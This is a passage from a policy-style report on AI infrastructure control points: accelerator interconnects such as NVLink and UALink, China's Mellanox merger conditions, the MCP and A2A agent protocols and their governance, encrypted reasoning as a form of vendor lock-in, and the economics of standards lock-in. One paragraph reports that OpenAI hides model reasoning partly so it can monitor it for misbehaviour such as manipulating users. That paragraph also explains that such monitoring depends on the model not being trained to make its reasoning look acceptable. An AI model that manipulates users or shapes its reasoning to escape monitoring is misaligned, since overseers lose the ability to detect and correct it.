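The 720 chips can be arranged as ten racks of 72, with NVLink 5 inside each rack and 50 GB/s links between racks. The chips in a rack first add up their gradients over the fast links, so that each holds the rack's total for a single 1.94 GB block. Each chip exchanges only that block with its nine counterparts in the other racks, which takes 0.07 seconds, and the chips then share the results within their rack. The whole exchange takes about 0.38 seconds instead of 5.6, just about short enough to overlap fully with 0.4 seconds of calculation. Much slower links between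 racks are therefore good enough when the links inside each rack are fast.

Serving a model puts different demands on the links. The 70 GB model in the section on memory could produce at most 114 tokens a second for one user on one Blackwell accelerator. If eight accelerators share the weights, each needs 1.1 milliseconds per token to read its part. But they have to combine their partial results about twice per layer, or 160 times per token in a model with 80 layers. These messages are small, so the fixed delay matters more than bandwidth. The limit is about 530 tokens a second if each exchange adds a delay of 5 microseconds, and about 230 if it adds 20.

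### Nvidia's links

Nvidia introduced NVLink in 2016 at 160 GB a second per accelerator, counting both directions. It reached 600 GB a second on the A100, the speed the US government used as its limit for chip exports to China in 2022. It now runs at 3,600 GB a second.

How Nvidia wires a rack matters as much as the speed of its links. Nvidia (2025) showed in conference slides that a Blackwell rack contains 18 switch chips and that each of the 72 accelerators has one link to every switch chip. Any accelerator can therefore reach any other at full speed through a single switch, and only Nvidia makes these switches.

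For scale-out, Nvidia sells both InfiniBand, a type of network that came from supercomputers, and Ethernet, the standard network of ordinary data centers. It got InfiniBand by buying Mellanox, an Israeli company, for $6.9 billion in 2020. Customers have since moved toward Ethernet. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* reports that in the Blackwell generation, Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet outsold its InfiniBand by a large margin. It adds that standard Ethernet still performs far worse unless a company puts a lot of work into proprietary improvements.

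### What NVLink Fusion allows

In May 2025 Nvidia began to license NVLink to other chipmakers under the name NVLink Fusion. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* sets out the two uses that Nvidia approved at the time:

- A customer could connect its own CPU, the general-purpose processor that manages a server, to Nvidia's accelerators.
- A customer could connect its own accelerator to Nvidia's CPU.

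A customer could not use NVLink to join its own CPUs to its own accelerators, even through Nvidia's switches, so every system had to include an Nvidia CPU or accelerator. It was unclear whether customers also had to use Nvidia's network adapters and management software.

Nvidia seems to have relaxed these terms. Its slides from August 2025 show a rack with places for a custom accelerator, a custom CPU and a custom network adapter, though it is unclear from them whether one customer may fill all three. That December, Amazon announced that its Trainium4 accelerator would support NVLink Fusion and share racks with Amazon's CPUs and adapters.

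Nvidia still supplies the switches, as well as the part that connects custom accelerators to them. That part is a bridge chiplet, a small die that sits between the accelerator and the NVLink network, according to BrainAI Pro's *Scaling AI Inference with NVIDIA NVLink Fusion* (2025), a copy of an Nvidia technical post. The accelerator connects to the bridge through UCIe, an open standard for joining dies.

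Nvidia has since extended the program to memory. It offers NVHBM, a version of high-bandwidth memory with a base die and controller that Nvidia designed. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, will be the first to work with it. An Amazon accelerator could contain an Nvidia bridge and an Nvidia memory controller, and exchange data through Nvidia switches.

This arrangement saves Amazon the cost of designing a rack, lets it mix its own accelerators with Nvidia's, and gives it a link that already works. In exchange, Nvidia earns money from accelerators that compete with its own and can decide when those competitors get faster switches. Amazon used its own links for earlier Trainium chips, so it could refuse bad terms, but only by redesigning a later chip.

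### The alternatives

Several groups and companies offer other ways to connect accelerators. In this table, speeds per chip are totals for both directions, while lane and adapter speeds are for one direction.

| Link | Who controls the specification | Latest version | Speed | Largest group | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | Nvidia | NVLink 6 | 3.6 TB/s per chip | 72, with 1,152 planned | Shipping |
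| UALink | Industry consortium | 2.0 (2026) | 200 Gb/s per lane in version 1.0 | 1,024 | Full range expected around 2027 |
| ESUN | Open Compute Project | 1.0 | Depends on the Ethernet switch | More than 1,000 | Marvell expects first revenue as early as 2027 |
| Scale-Up Ethernet | Broadcom | 2025 framework | Depends on the Ethernet switch | At least 1,024 | Broadcom's switches are shipping |
| Ultra Ethernet | Industry consortium | 1.0 (2025) | Up to 800 Gb/s per adapter | About a million, for scale-out | Adapters are shipping |
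| Inter-Chip Interconnect | Google | Ironwood TPU | 1.2 TB/s per chip | 9,216 | In Google's data centers |
| UnifiedBus | Huawei | 2.0 (2025) | 2 TB/s per chip | 15,488 planned | Earlier version shipped in 384-chip systems |

The group sizes are not directly comparable. Each Google TPU connects to six neighbors in a three-dimensional grid, so data for a distant chip passes through other chips on the way. This lets Google build very large groups without the kind of switch that Nvidia uses, but Google has to plan carefully which chips exchange the most data. Huawei's largest group appears in a product plan from September 2025. Huawei published the UnifiedBus specification for other companies to use, but it decides what goes into the next version.

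UALink is the most direct challenge to NVLink. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and others announced it in May 2024, and the UALink Consortium (2025) approved version 1.0 the following April. In 2025 The Next Platform calculated that a port with 16 lanes would carry 800 GB a second, counting both directions, close to the 900 GB a second of NVLink on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has since quadrupled the H100's speed with NVLink 6, and an accelerator would need 72 UALink lanes to match it.

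The consortium released version 2.0 in April 2026, before any hardware based on the first version had reached the market, as *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA's Grip on AI Interconnects* points out. The new version lets switches do some of the arithmetic, as Nvidia's can. The consortium's chairman, Kurtis Bowman of AMD, said in Converge Digest's *Kurtis Bowman, Chairman, UALink Consortium* that he expected accelerators, switches and licensed designs to be fully available around 2027.

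Ultra Ethernet deals mainly with scale-out, where it competes with InfiniBand. It adds features that large AI networks need, and its specification was 565 pages long in the draft that SemiAnalysis reviewed. ESUN and Broadcom's Scale-Up Ethernet adapt Ethernet for use inside the rack. According to APNIC's *Scale-up fabrics* (2025), Broadcom wrote its specification alone and then sought to standardize it through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data center designs.

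### The move to Ethernet in 2026

AMD did the most to promote UALink, but its new Helios racks send UALink messages over Ethernet instead of using UALink switches. udn's *AMD Helios 啟動量產 智邦、貿聯、台燿迎新商機* (2026) reports that twelve Broadcom Tomahawk 6 switch chips connect the rack's 72 accelerators. Each chip has 512 lanes of 200 gigabits a second, so the twelve together could carry 2.1 TB a second in each direction for every accelerator. On paper, that is enough to match NVLink 6, which carries 1.8 TB a second. Singal's *Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet* (2026) reports that Microsoft is an early customer.

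AMD probably chose Ethernet because it could buy the switches, whereas Nvidia had to develop its own for NVLink. Mynavi News' *Instinct MI455Xを束ねるラックスケールAI基盤「AMD Helios」を読み解く* (2026) suggests this reason. It also expects the delay to be rather long for a scale-up network, because each switch has to look up where to send the data. AMD could shorten the delay with special switch software, but Mynavi News thinks this is unlikely. If the delay is long, Helios should lose little performance in training but more when it serves individual users at high speed, as in the eight-chip example.

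In December 2026 Marvell, which designs custom chips for large cloud companies, canceled its UALink switches. Its chief executive, Matt Murphy, said its leading customers had moved to Ethernet and there was no longer a market for dedicated UALink switches, according to Tom's Hardware's *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (2026). Murphy has a reason to say that "Ethernet always wins", because Marvell also sells Ethernet switches. But Marvell had been developing both kinds, and its decision to cancel one is better evidence than his prediction. Astera Labs is now the only prominent independent company developing native UALink switches.

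Ethernet has an economic advantage here because a switch maker can use much of the same design inside racks and between them, which spreads the development cost over far more sales. Ethernet hardware may continue to carry UALink's messages, as in Helios, but some customers will probably move to ESUN, which does not require any particular format for messages between accelerators.

Many companies support an open standard while also working with Nvidia:

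- Astera Labs and Marvell both joined NVLink Fusion as partners that help customers add NVLink to their chips.
- Amazon helped to set up the UALink consortium and is now adopting NVLink Fusion.
- Intel was among UALink's founders, and it later agreed to make CPUs for Nvidia's AI systems.
- Nvidia itself supports ESUN, along with AMD, Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft.

A chip designer loses little by supporting both, because it gets paid whichever link the customer chooses. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence that a standard will succeed. Switch orders are much better evidence, and in 2026 they went to Ethernet.

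### Who has control under an open specification

An open specification lets anyone build compatible equipment, but it doesn't guarantee that several companies will. For example, an industry association publishes the InfiniBand standard, yet Nvidia has been by far the largest supplier since it bought Mellanox. Ethernet has more competition because Broadcom, Marvell, Cisco and Nvidia all make fast switch chips. Still, AMD depends on Broadcom for Helios for now, and Broadcom also helps Google design its TPUs, which compete with AMD's chips.

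Optical parts may become more important because copper cables carry signals at these speeds for only a meter or two, so groups of chips much larger than a rack need lasers and fiber. Marvell has almost no revenue from optical links for scale-up today but expects more than $1 billion a year by the end of its 2028 fiscal year, according to MarketBeat's *What Marvell Technology (MRVL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. In November 2026, Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum, a leading maker of lasers for optical networks, in a deal that CNA's *Marvell lifts full-year revenue outlook, shares slip on Lumentum deal worries* values at $115 billion. If regulators approve the deal, other makers of Ethernet equipment may have to buy lasers from a direct competitor. Many of these lasers use indium phosphide, and China requires licenses to export it.

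Patents can restrict an open standard too. Members of a consortium usually promise to license the patents that the standard requires, but that promise does not bind outsiders. Nvidia has worked on scale-up links for a decade and could in principle sue companies that build UALink products. In The Next Platform's view, the rest of the industry would unite against Nvidia if it tried to sue, which may be why it has not done so yet.

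Equipment from different makers also needs testing before a buyer can safely mix it. In April 2026 Bowman said that UALink's certification program would start later that year. Until it does, buyers have to trust the suppliers' own tests, and the safest choice is to buy everything from one supplier. Nvidia decides which products are compatible with NVLink.

The company that knows a specification first can build for it first. Mynavi News found no published specification for UALink over Ethernet in August 2026, even though AMD had already designed Helios around it. Without one, another chipmaker could not reliably make an accelerator for a Helios rack, although UALink itself is open. A head start matters more as products change faster, and Nvidia now releases new accelerators every year, according to the OECD.

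By Fishman's tests, Nvidia's links are a weaker chokepoint than its accelerators. A company that designs its own accelerators can connect them over Ethernet with switches from several suppliers, and Google and Huawei do not need Nvidia's links. But anyone who buys Nvidia's newest racks has to take NVLink with them. The OECD warns in its overview of AI infrastructure that firms with market power may bundle products in ways that harm competitors. China's government had raised the same concern about Nvidia several years earlier.

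### China's case over Mellanox

Nvidia needed China's approval to buy Mellanox because both companies had large sales there. The Chinese market regulator found that Nvidia had 95 to 100 percent of the Chinese market for GPU accelerators and Mellanox had 80 to 85 percent of the market for specialized network equipment such as InfiniBand, according to Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020). Clayton and colleagues' formula, with an elasticity of 2, implies that losing Mellanox would have made that equipment 5 to 6.7 times as expensive for Chinese buyers.

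The review took almost a year. In April 2020 the regulator approved the purchase on several conditions:

- Nvidia could not force customers to buy its accelerators and Mellanox's equipment together.
- It had to keep supplying both on fair terms and let customers stockpile up to a year's worth.
- Mellanox's equipment had to keep working with other companies' products, and its communication software had to remain open source.
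- Nvidia had to keep the accelerator and network teams separate and protect confidential information from competitors.

The regulator also required Nvidia to give competitors information about new Mellanox products within 90 days of making them available to itself, according to Engadget's *Chinese regulators are investigating NVIDIA for potential antitrust violations* (2024). With annual product releases, 90 days is a quarter of the time before the next model. Akin Gump thought the rules on stockpiling and open-source software were partly meant to protect Chinese customers from future American export controls. The United States introduced such controls two and a half years later, making it much harder for Nvidia to keep its promise to supply China.

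China began investigating Nvidia's compliance in December 2024, days after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. In September 2025 the regulator said Nvidia had broken the conditions. Its statement was one sentence and mentioned no punishment, according to PBS's *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*. Chinese and American officials were holding trade talks at the time, so Beijing probably wanted the finding partly as leverage.

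If so, it seems to have worked as one. After the truce that autumn, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said China would end its investigations of American chip companies, including those over antitrust. The regulator had announced no final finding by early December 2026.

The regulator had kept two of the 2020 conditions secret, which Akin Gump said was unprecedented in a Chinese merger decision. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US* reports that Moolenaar said on December 2, 2026 that Nvidia had agreed not to move critical technology to the United States in order to win approval. That agreement may be one of the secret conditions. *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America* (Shalev, 2026), a commentary newsletter, reports that Jensen Huang told senators the next day that it was "a non-public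 agreement", not a secret one, and that Nvidia had wanted to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel. Nvidia has grown from 2,500 employees in Israel when it bought Mellanox to about 7,000, which is consistent with both his explanation and Moolenaar's.

If Moolenaar is right, China influenced where Nvidia develops its network technology without owning any of it, because China could keep Nvidia out of a market the company wanted. That leverage has probably weakened as American controls and Chinese competitors have reduced Nvidia's sales in China. The conditions ran for six years, so since April 2026 Nvidia has been free to ask the regulator to lift them, but an unfinished investigation would give Beijing a reason to refuse.

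## Protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to each other

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It needs access to tools such as calendars, databases and payment systems, and sometimes to other agents. Agents now usually connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024.

### How an assistant books a lunch

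Suppose a user asks an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to book lunch with a colleague on Friday. The company behind the user's calendar runs an MCP server, a program that accepts requests in MCP's format. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, which Model Context Protocol (2026) describes, the booking could go like this:

1. The user connects the calendar. The assistant opens the calendar company's login page, the user approves, and the assistant receives a digital token that permits certain actions.
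2. The assistant requests a list of the server's tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, what it does and what inputs it needs. A tool called "create_event" might need a title, a time and a guest list.
3. The assistant passes this list to the language model with the user's request. The model picks "create_event" and fills in the inputs.
4. The assistant sends the call to the server.
5. If the action needs confirmation, the server returns a question, such as whether to email the colleague an invitation. The assistant shows it to the user, then sends the call again with the answer attached.
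6. The server creates the event and returns the result, which the model uses to write its reply.

The assistant's software sits between the model and the calendar, so the company that makes the assistant decides which tools are available to the model and can require its own confirmations. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the label is only a hint.

### What a shared protocol saves

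Without a shared protocol, connecting M assistants to N tools takes M × N custom connections. With one, each assistant and each tool implements the protocol once, for M + N implementations. For 10 assistants and 1,000 tools, that is 1,010 implementations instead of 10,000 connections. Newcomers gain the most, because an eleventh assistant needs one MCP implementation, rather than 1,000 new connections, to match the first ten.

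Logins have been harder to simplify. Developers traditionally register an app by hand with every service it uses, so the same 10 assistants and 1,000 tools would need 10,000 registrations. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, explains that MCP has to connect programs that have never dealt with each other, and that attackers can exploit this by tricking users into granting access. The July version moves toward having each assistant publish one file describing itself, which any server can read.

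### Agents that hire other agents

An MCP call usually specifies exactly what a tool should do. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent hand a whole task to another and leave it to work out the details. For example, a travel assistant could ask an airline's agent to rebook a canceled flight without knowing how the airline's systems work.

An agent offers its services by publishing an "agent card" that lists what it can do and how to reach it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Other agents read the card and send it tasks. The first stable version of A2A, from March 2026, added signed cards, which let an agent check that a card comes from the company it names. Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant built into its phones' operating system, to agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is adopting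 it so that phone assistants can send messages and start calls.

The two protocols overlap. An MCP server can now accept a long job and give the assistant a reference number for checking on it later, which covers some of what A2A does.

When an agent makes a purchase, the merchant needs evidence that the customer agreed to it. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). The shopper's agent and the merchant's agent discuss products and prices over A2A, and AP2 supplies the authorization to pay. An identity protocol establishes whom an agent represents and what that person or company has allowed it to do. MCP takes most of this from OAuth and OpenID Connect, older standards that many websites use for logins. Payment and identity standards for agents are less settled than MCP itself, and the industry set up working groups on agent identity and commerce only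 in early 2026.

### From Anthropic and Google to a foundation

MCP began as an internal project to solve a problem Anthropic's teams had, as the company's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, says in Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. Independent developers adopted it quickly, and OpenAI and Google then announced support. By December 2025 it worked in ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot as well as Claude.

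That month, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025), and IBM merged its own agent protocol into A2A two months later. In August 2026, A2A also moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 in eight months.

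The best-known measure of MCP's growth is monthly downloads of the software kits programmers use to add it to their products. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reported 97 million downloads and 10,000 active servers. By July 2026, monthly downloads had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and the MCP project put them close to 500 million. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so these figures are better evidence of growth than of how many people use MCP. Honeycomb, a monitoring software company, provides a more direct sign of use. It says agents now make nearly 20 percent of the interactive queries on its service.

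Older standards bodies have influenced MCP mainly through the specifications it builds on, such as OAuth from the Internet Engineering Task Force. Governments have played a smaller role. Government agencies and national laboratories were among the foundation's new members in May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). But the free membership for government bodies comes without a vote or a board seat.

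### Who can change the rules

The foundation's board sets the budget and admits new projects, but it does not decide what goes into the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's governance document gives the final say to two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and calls the role "Benevolent Dictator for Life". They appoint and remove the Core Maintainers, who steer the specification, and can veto any decision. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, and those changes need approval from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's legal entity for such projects.

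Soria Parra works at Anthropic, and so does Delimarsky, according to Builder Daily's *MCP expands maintainer team* (2026). Anthropic's employees therefore still seem to have final authority over MCP, even though the company has given the protocol away. The Core Maintainers include people from Amazon and OpenAI, but the Lead Maintainers could in principle remove them. According to the document, maintainers serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. This rule may restrain them somewhat, but it would be hard to enforce in a dispute that mattered to Anthropic.

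Agent2Agent (A2A) gives its votes to companies instead. Under the March 2026 version of its governance rules, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM each appoint one member of an eight-seat committee. Four members are enough for a meeting, and decisions need a majority of those present, so three companies could pass a change but no single company could block one. OpenAI and Anthropic have no seat. The rules describe this as a startup phase and provide for a new arrangement after 18 months, which would be around December 2026.

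Companies can buy influence over the Agentic AI Foundation as a whole. Each of its eight Platinum memberships costs $350,000 and comes with a seat on the board and one representative on the committee that reviews new projects. All eight are taken. The eight member companies could hinder a competing protocol by keeping it out of the foundation, but they could not stop anyone from using it.

MCP's license limits its maintainers' power. Anyone may copy, change and use the specification under the Apache License, and contributors keep the copyright in their own work. OpenAI and Google could continue with the previous version if the Lead Maintainers made a change that mainly helped Claude, though they might need a new name for it. The governance document refers trademark questions to the Linux Foundation's policies and does not name an owner, but the foundation usually holds its projects' trademarks.

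### Directories, approvals and closed data

A company that accepts every message that follows the protocol can still control who sends them. Claude's directory of connectors, for example, lists just over 950 MCP servers, less than a tenth of the number active in December 2025. Developers have to submit their servers to Anthropic for listing. Users can often add an unlisted server themselves, but few are likely to look for one when millions of people already use the listed connectors every day.

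At work, an employer may make the choice. An administrator can approve a connector once for the whole company, and employees get it automatically when they log in through an identity service such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra. A tool maker without the administrator's approval gains little from supporting MCP. The July version requires web requests to carry the tool's name outside the main message, so a company's network can count or block calls to a particular tool without reading their contents. This helps security and also gives whoever runs the network some of the power to watch traffic that Farrell and Newman called the panopticon effect.

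Defaults matter most on phones. Any app can support A2A, but Huawei makes Celia the built-in assistant in its operating system and decides which requests Celia passes on.

The owners of the data have a more basic form of control, because MCP can reach only what a service makes available to outside software. O'Reilly's *Protocols and Power*, a commentary on competition in AI, reports that Salesforce, Atlassian and Notion were limiting access by Glean, whose software searches its customers' workplace data, while launching products that compete with it. A platform may also share a user's posts and files but withhold the profile it has built from them. For example, ChatGPT remembers personal details between conversations, but other developers could not read those memories through OpenAI's interface, even with the user's consent.

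### Reasoning that cannot move to another model

Switching models partway through a task can be harder than switching tools. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies or uses a tool, and it works better if it can see them again later. OpenAI does not show these steps to developers. With its Responses API, the interface it recommends for building agents, OpenAI can store the steps and give the developer an ID to include in the next request, or the developer can keep an encrypted copy and send it back each time. When a conversation gets too long, OpenAI can compress it into a shorter encrypted record.

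Mozilla.ai, a company founded by the organization behind Firefox, describes this as a form of lock-in in *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*. A developer who moves a half-finished task from an OpenAI model to another company's model can transfer the visible conversation and its conclusions. But only OpenAI can decrypt the reasoning, so the new model has to reconstruct it. According to the article, Anthropic and Google also encrypt their models' reasoning. Mozilla.ai sells software for switching between models, so it has an interest in making the problem sound serious.

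Its main evidence is a test that OpenAI published in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, when the test software discarded its reasoning after every move. When the software kept its reasoning and compressed long conversations, the model scored 38.3 percent and produced a sixth as much text. This comparison exaggerates how much performance a developer would lose by switching models, because the first setup also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew long (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). A developer who switched would normally give the new model the full record.

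ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a later test that is a better guide. In the standard setup, the model could carry forward plain-text notes, which another company's model could also read. The table compares this with a setup that kept the model's hidden reasoning and compressed long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Plain notes | Hidden reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
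| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |

The hidden record made the model both better and cheaper, even at maximum effort. But these games depend unusually heavily on remembering what the player has already worked out. *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) reports that keeping the reasoning improved GPT-5's score by only 5 percent on TAUBench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks. Many business tasks are probably closer to those tasks than to the games.

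The lock-in also lasts only as long as the task. A developer can finish one job with GPT-6 Astra and start the next with Claude without losing any reasoning the new job needs. The lock-in will matter more as agents take on jobs that last for days or weeks. Memories that a provider keeps across conversations can lock in a customer for much longer.

Coffey and Mital, who work at OpenAI, give several reasons for hiding the reasoning. It may contain false or harmful material that the model would leave out of its final answer. OpenAI also wants to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehavior, such as manipulating a user. It thinks this monitoring works only if the model isn't trained to make its reasoning look acceptable, and it doesn't want to show users reasoning without that training. Coffey and Mital also mention competitive risks, presumably because other companies could train their own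 models on the reasoning. They say carrying the reasoning between steps reduces delays and costs.

In the blog post *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API*, software engineer Goedecke objects to how OpenAI promotes the interface, but not to the company hiding its models' reasoning. If developers could see the reasoning, they could send it back through OpenAI's older, simpler interface and get the same benefit. Prashant Mital has pointed out, in comments reported by VentureBeat, that developers can store the encrypted reasoning themselves rather than leave their data with OpenAI. That addresses a privacy concern but doesn't help a developer who wants to leave OpenAI. Safety and commercial interest both favor hiding the reasoning, so the design gives little indication of which mattered more to OpenAI.

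### Can a protocol keep a market open?

*Protocols and Power* argues that protocols can shape markets more quickly and directly than regulation. As models become easier to replace, the advantage passes to whoever holds the user's context (conversations, files and preferences). More context produces better answers, which attract more users, who supply more context. Newcomers have a chance to compete if any assistant can get the same context with the user's permission, but users will be reluctant to leave if each large company keeps it.

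O'Reilly's article concedes that open protocols have not always kept markets competitive. The protocols for browsers and email are open, so anyone can build a browser or an email service, yet Google came to dominate both markets with better products that worked well together. The article therefore calls for rules requiring the largest platforms to give approved developers free access to a user's data when the user agrees. The proposal is modelled on a European Union law that requires banks to share account data with licensed companies. Regulators would find this harder for AI, because bank records have a standard form and a user's conversations, code and habits do not.

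Controlling a protocol may not give anyone much power. An MCP call consists mostly of a tool's name, its inputs and a result, so a few engineers could write a program that translates it into another format. The same program would work for most tools, since they all use the same format. Five engineers working for three months at $500,000 a year each would cost $625,000. Moving a company's software off CUDA, in the earlier example, cost about $11 million, and the result could still run slowly. Coding agents should make translation even cheaper.

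The July 2026 version of MCP was a partial test of this because it changed how programs connect, which broke compatibility with older software. Cloud companies and tool makers released working versions within days, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*. They had already had a nearly final draft for ten weeks, and many of them wanted the change. Companies would resist a hostile change more, and they could also respond by staying on the old version.

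MCP is therefore not a chokepoint by Fishman's tests, even if it passes the one on market share. Substitutes would be available within months at most. Anthropic would also hurt itself by trying to exclude others, because Claude benefits from every tool that supports MCP. Huawei's case shows how little leverage these protocols would give the United States. Washington cut the company off from TSMC's factories in 2020, but Huawei uses A2A, a protocol that Google created, and has joined the Agentic AI Foundation as a Gold member.

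But a translator cannot supply a user's login, an administrator's approval or a place in Claude's directory. A tool maker that Anthropic leaves out can still reach people through ChatGPT or Gemini, so no single directory has anywhere near the market share that Fishman requires. The services that hold a customer's data are in a stronger position, but each customer's data gives them power only over that customer. If a company keeps ten years of messages in Slack, which Salesforce owns, no other supplier can provide those messages, and Salesforce loses little by refusing access to a small competitor such as Glean.

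## How early standards choices persist and compound

Tools and AI assistants support MCP largely because other tools and assistants already do. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, because each new user makes a technology more valuable to the next one. It can keep a technology in use long after the original reasons for choosing it no longer apply.

### How a market tips

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of such markets, first in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order and keep whatever they choose. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

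Suppose each adopter values her favorite at 2 points more than the alternative, and each technology gains 0.1 points for every earlier adopter. The first arrivals follow their own tastes, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one each time, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. An adopter who prefers B will choose A anyway if

0.1 × (A's adopters − B's adopters) > 2

which happens when A's lead passes 20. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. The same applies to B. Since either technology wins with a lead of 21, the market takes an average of 21 × 21 = 441 adopters to settle. If each earlier adopter added 0.2 points instead, a lead of 11 would be enough and the average would fall to 121.

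| A's lead so far | Chance that A wins | Average number of further adopters before the market settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 441 |
| 5 | 62% | 416 |
| 10 | 74% | 341 |
| 15 | 86% | 216 |
| 20 | 98% | 41 |

Even a lead of five customers, which might come from one good week, noticeably improves A's chances. Arthur calls such causes "small events". An observer who knew every customer's preferences, but not the order in which the customers would arrive, could predict that one technology would take the whole market but not which one. If popularity made a technology less attractive, for example by driving up the price of its materials, small events would cancel out and the market would split evenly.

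### When the worse technology wins

Suppose A's supporters value A 4 points more than B, while B's supporters still value B only 2 points more than A. People would be 1 point better off on average if everyone used A rather than B. A's supporters now choose A until B leads by 41, but B's supporters still choose B only until A leads by 21. B therefore wins in 21 cases out of 62, or about a third of the time.

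A technology can also win because it is better at the start. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, discusses an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets 10 points from A and 4 from B, but B becomes the better choice after 30 adoptions. Everyone chooses A because nobody gains by being the first to try B.

Liebowitz and Margolis, two economists and leading critics of this theory, reply that B's owner could pay people to adopt it early. Suppose A's value rises by 0.1 points per adopter and B's by 0.3, which fits the example. Discounts that start at 6 points and shrink as B improves would cost 63 points in total, and no further discounts would be needed after 20 adopters. Over 100 adopters, B would create 390 points more value than A, so the owner could recover the cost by charging later adopters.

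Technology companies spend heavily to establish their products early, as Nvidia did with CUDA. *W. Brian Arthur* of the Santa Fe Institute quotes Eric Schmidt, then Sun Microsystems' chief technology officer, as saying that Sun launched its programming language Java "based on Arthur's ideas". But a company that pays to establish a standard usually wants to control it afterwards, so private ownership can both prevent a bad choice of standard and create a chokepoint.

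Lock-in is also less likely if the benefits of adoption stop growing. Suppose, in the original example, that a technology stops improving after 50 adopters, when its network is worth 5 points. A competitor with 30 adopters and a network worth 3 points is safe, because the leader's advantage can't exceed 2 points. Arthur concludes that two technologies can share a market in such cases. The market for AI assistants may be one of them, since an assistant that can reach the few hundred services its users need gains little from thousands more.

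### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example of an early standard that persisted is the QWERTY keyboard, which the Stanford economic historian Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In the 1860s Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, designed a typewriter whose typebars struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see them. When two bars jammed, the machine kept printing the same letter until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes rearranged the keys to make jams rarer, and Remington's mechanics finished the layout in 1873.

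At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Competitors soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that most employers had. Changing a machine's keys was becoming cheaper and retraining typists more expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. AMD made a similar choice when it designed its HIP language to resemble CUDA.

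David also argues that the industry settled on the wrong keyboard. He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's layout became so much faster that they repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis challenged this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Their Reason article *Typing Errors* (1996) describes the Navy study. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard for 83 hours sped up by 75 percent, while 18 who retrained on QWERTY sped up by 28 percent. But the study does not explain how the Navy picked either group. It also measured starting speeds differently for the two groups, which cut the QWERTY typists' measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

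Correcting the measurement would raise the QWERTY gain to roughly 50 percent. That is still below 75 percent, but the two groups were small and may have differed from the start, so comparing them proves little. Three later ergonomic studies found Dvorak's layout only 2 to 6 percent faster. At 5 percent, a typist who spent 83 hours retraining would need about 1,700 hours of typing to recover that time, or more than three years at two hours each working day.

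David's explanation of why QWERTY lasted is convincing, but his claim that it was an expensive mistake is not. Beginners have no old habits to unlearn, and most computers can switch layouts for free, yet hardly anyone chooses Dvorak. Its advantage is probably too small for most people to care about.

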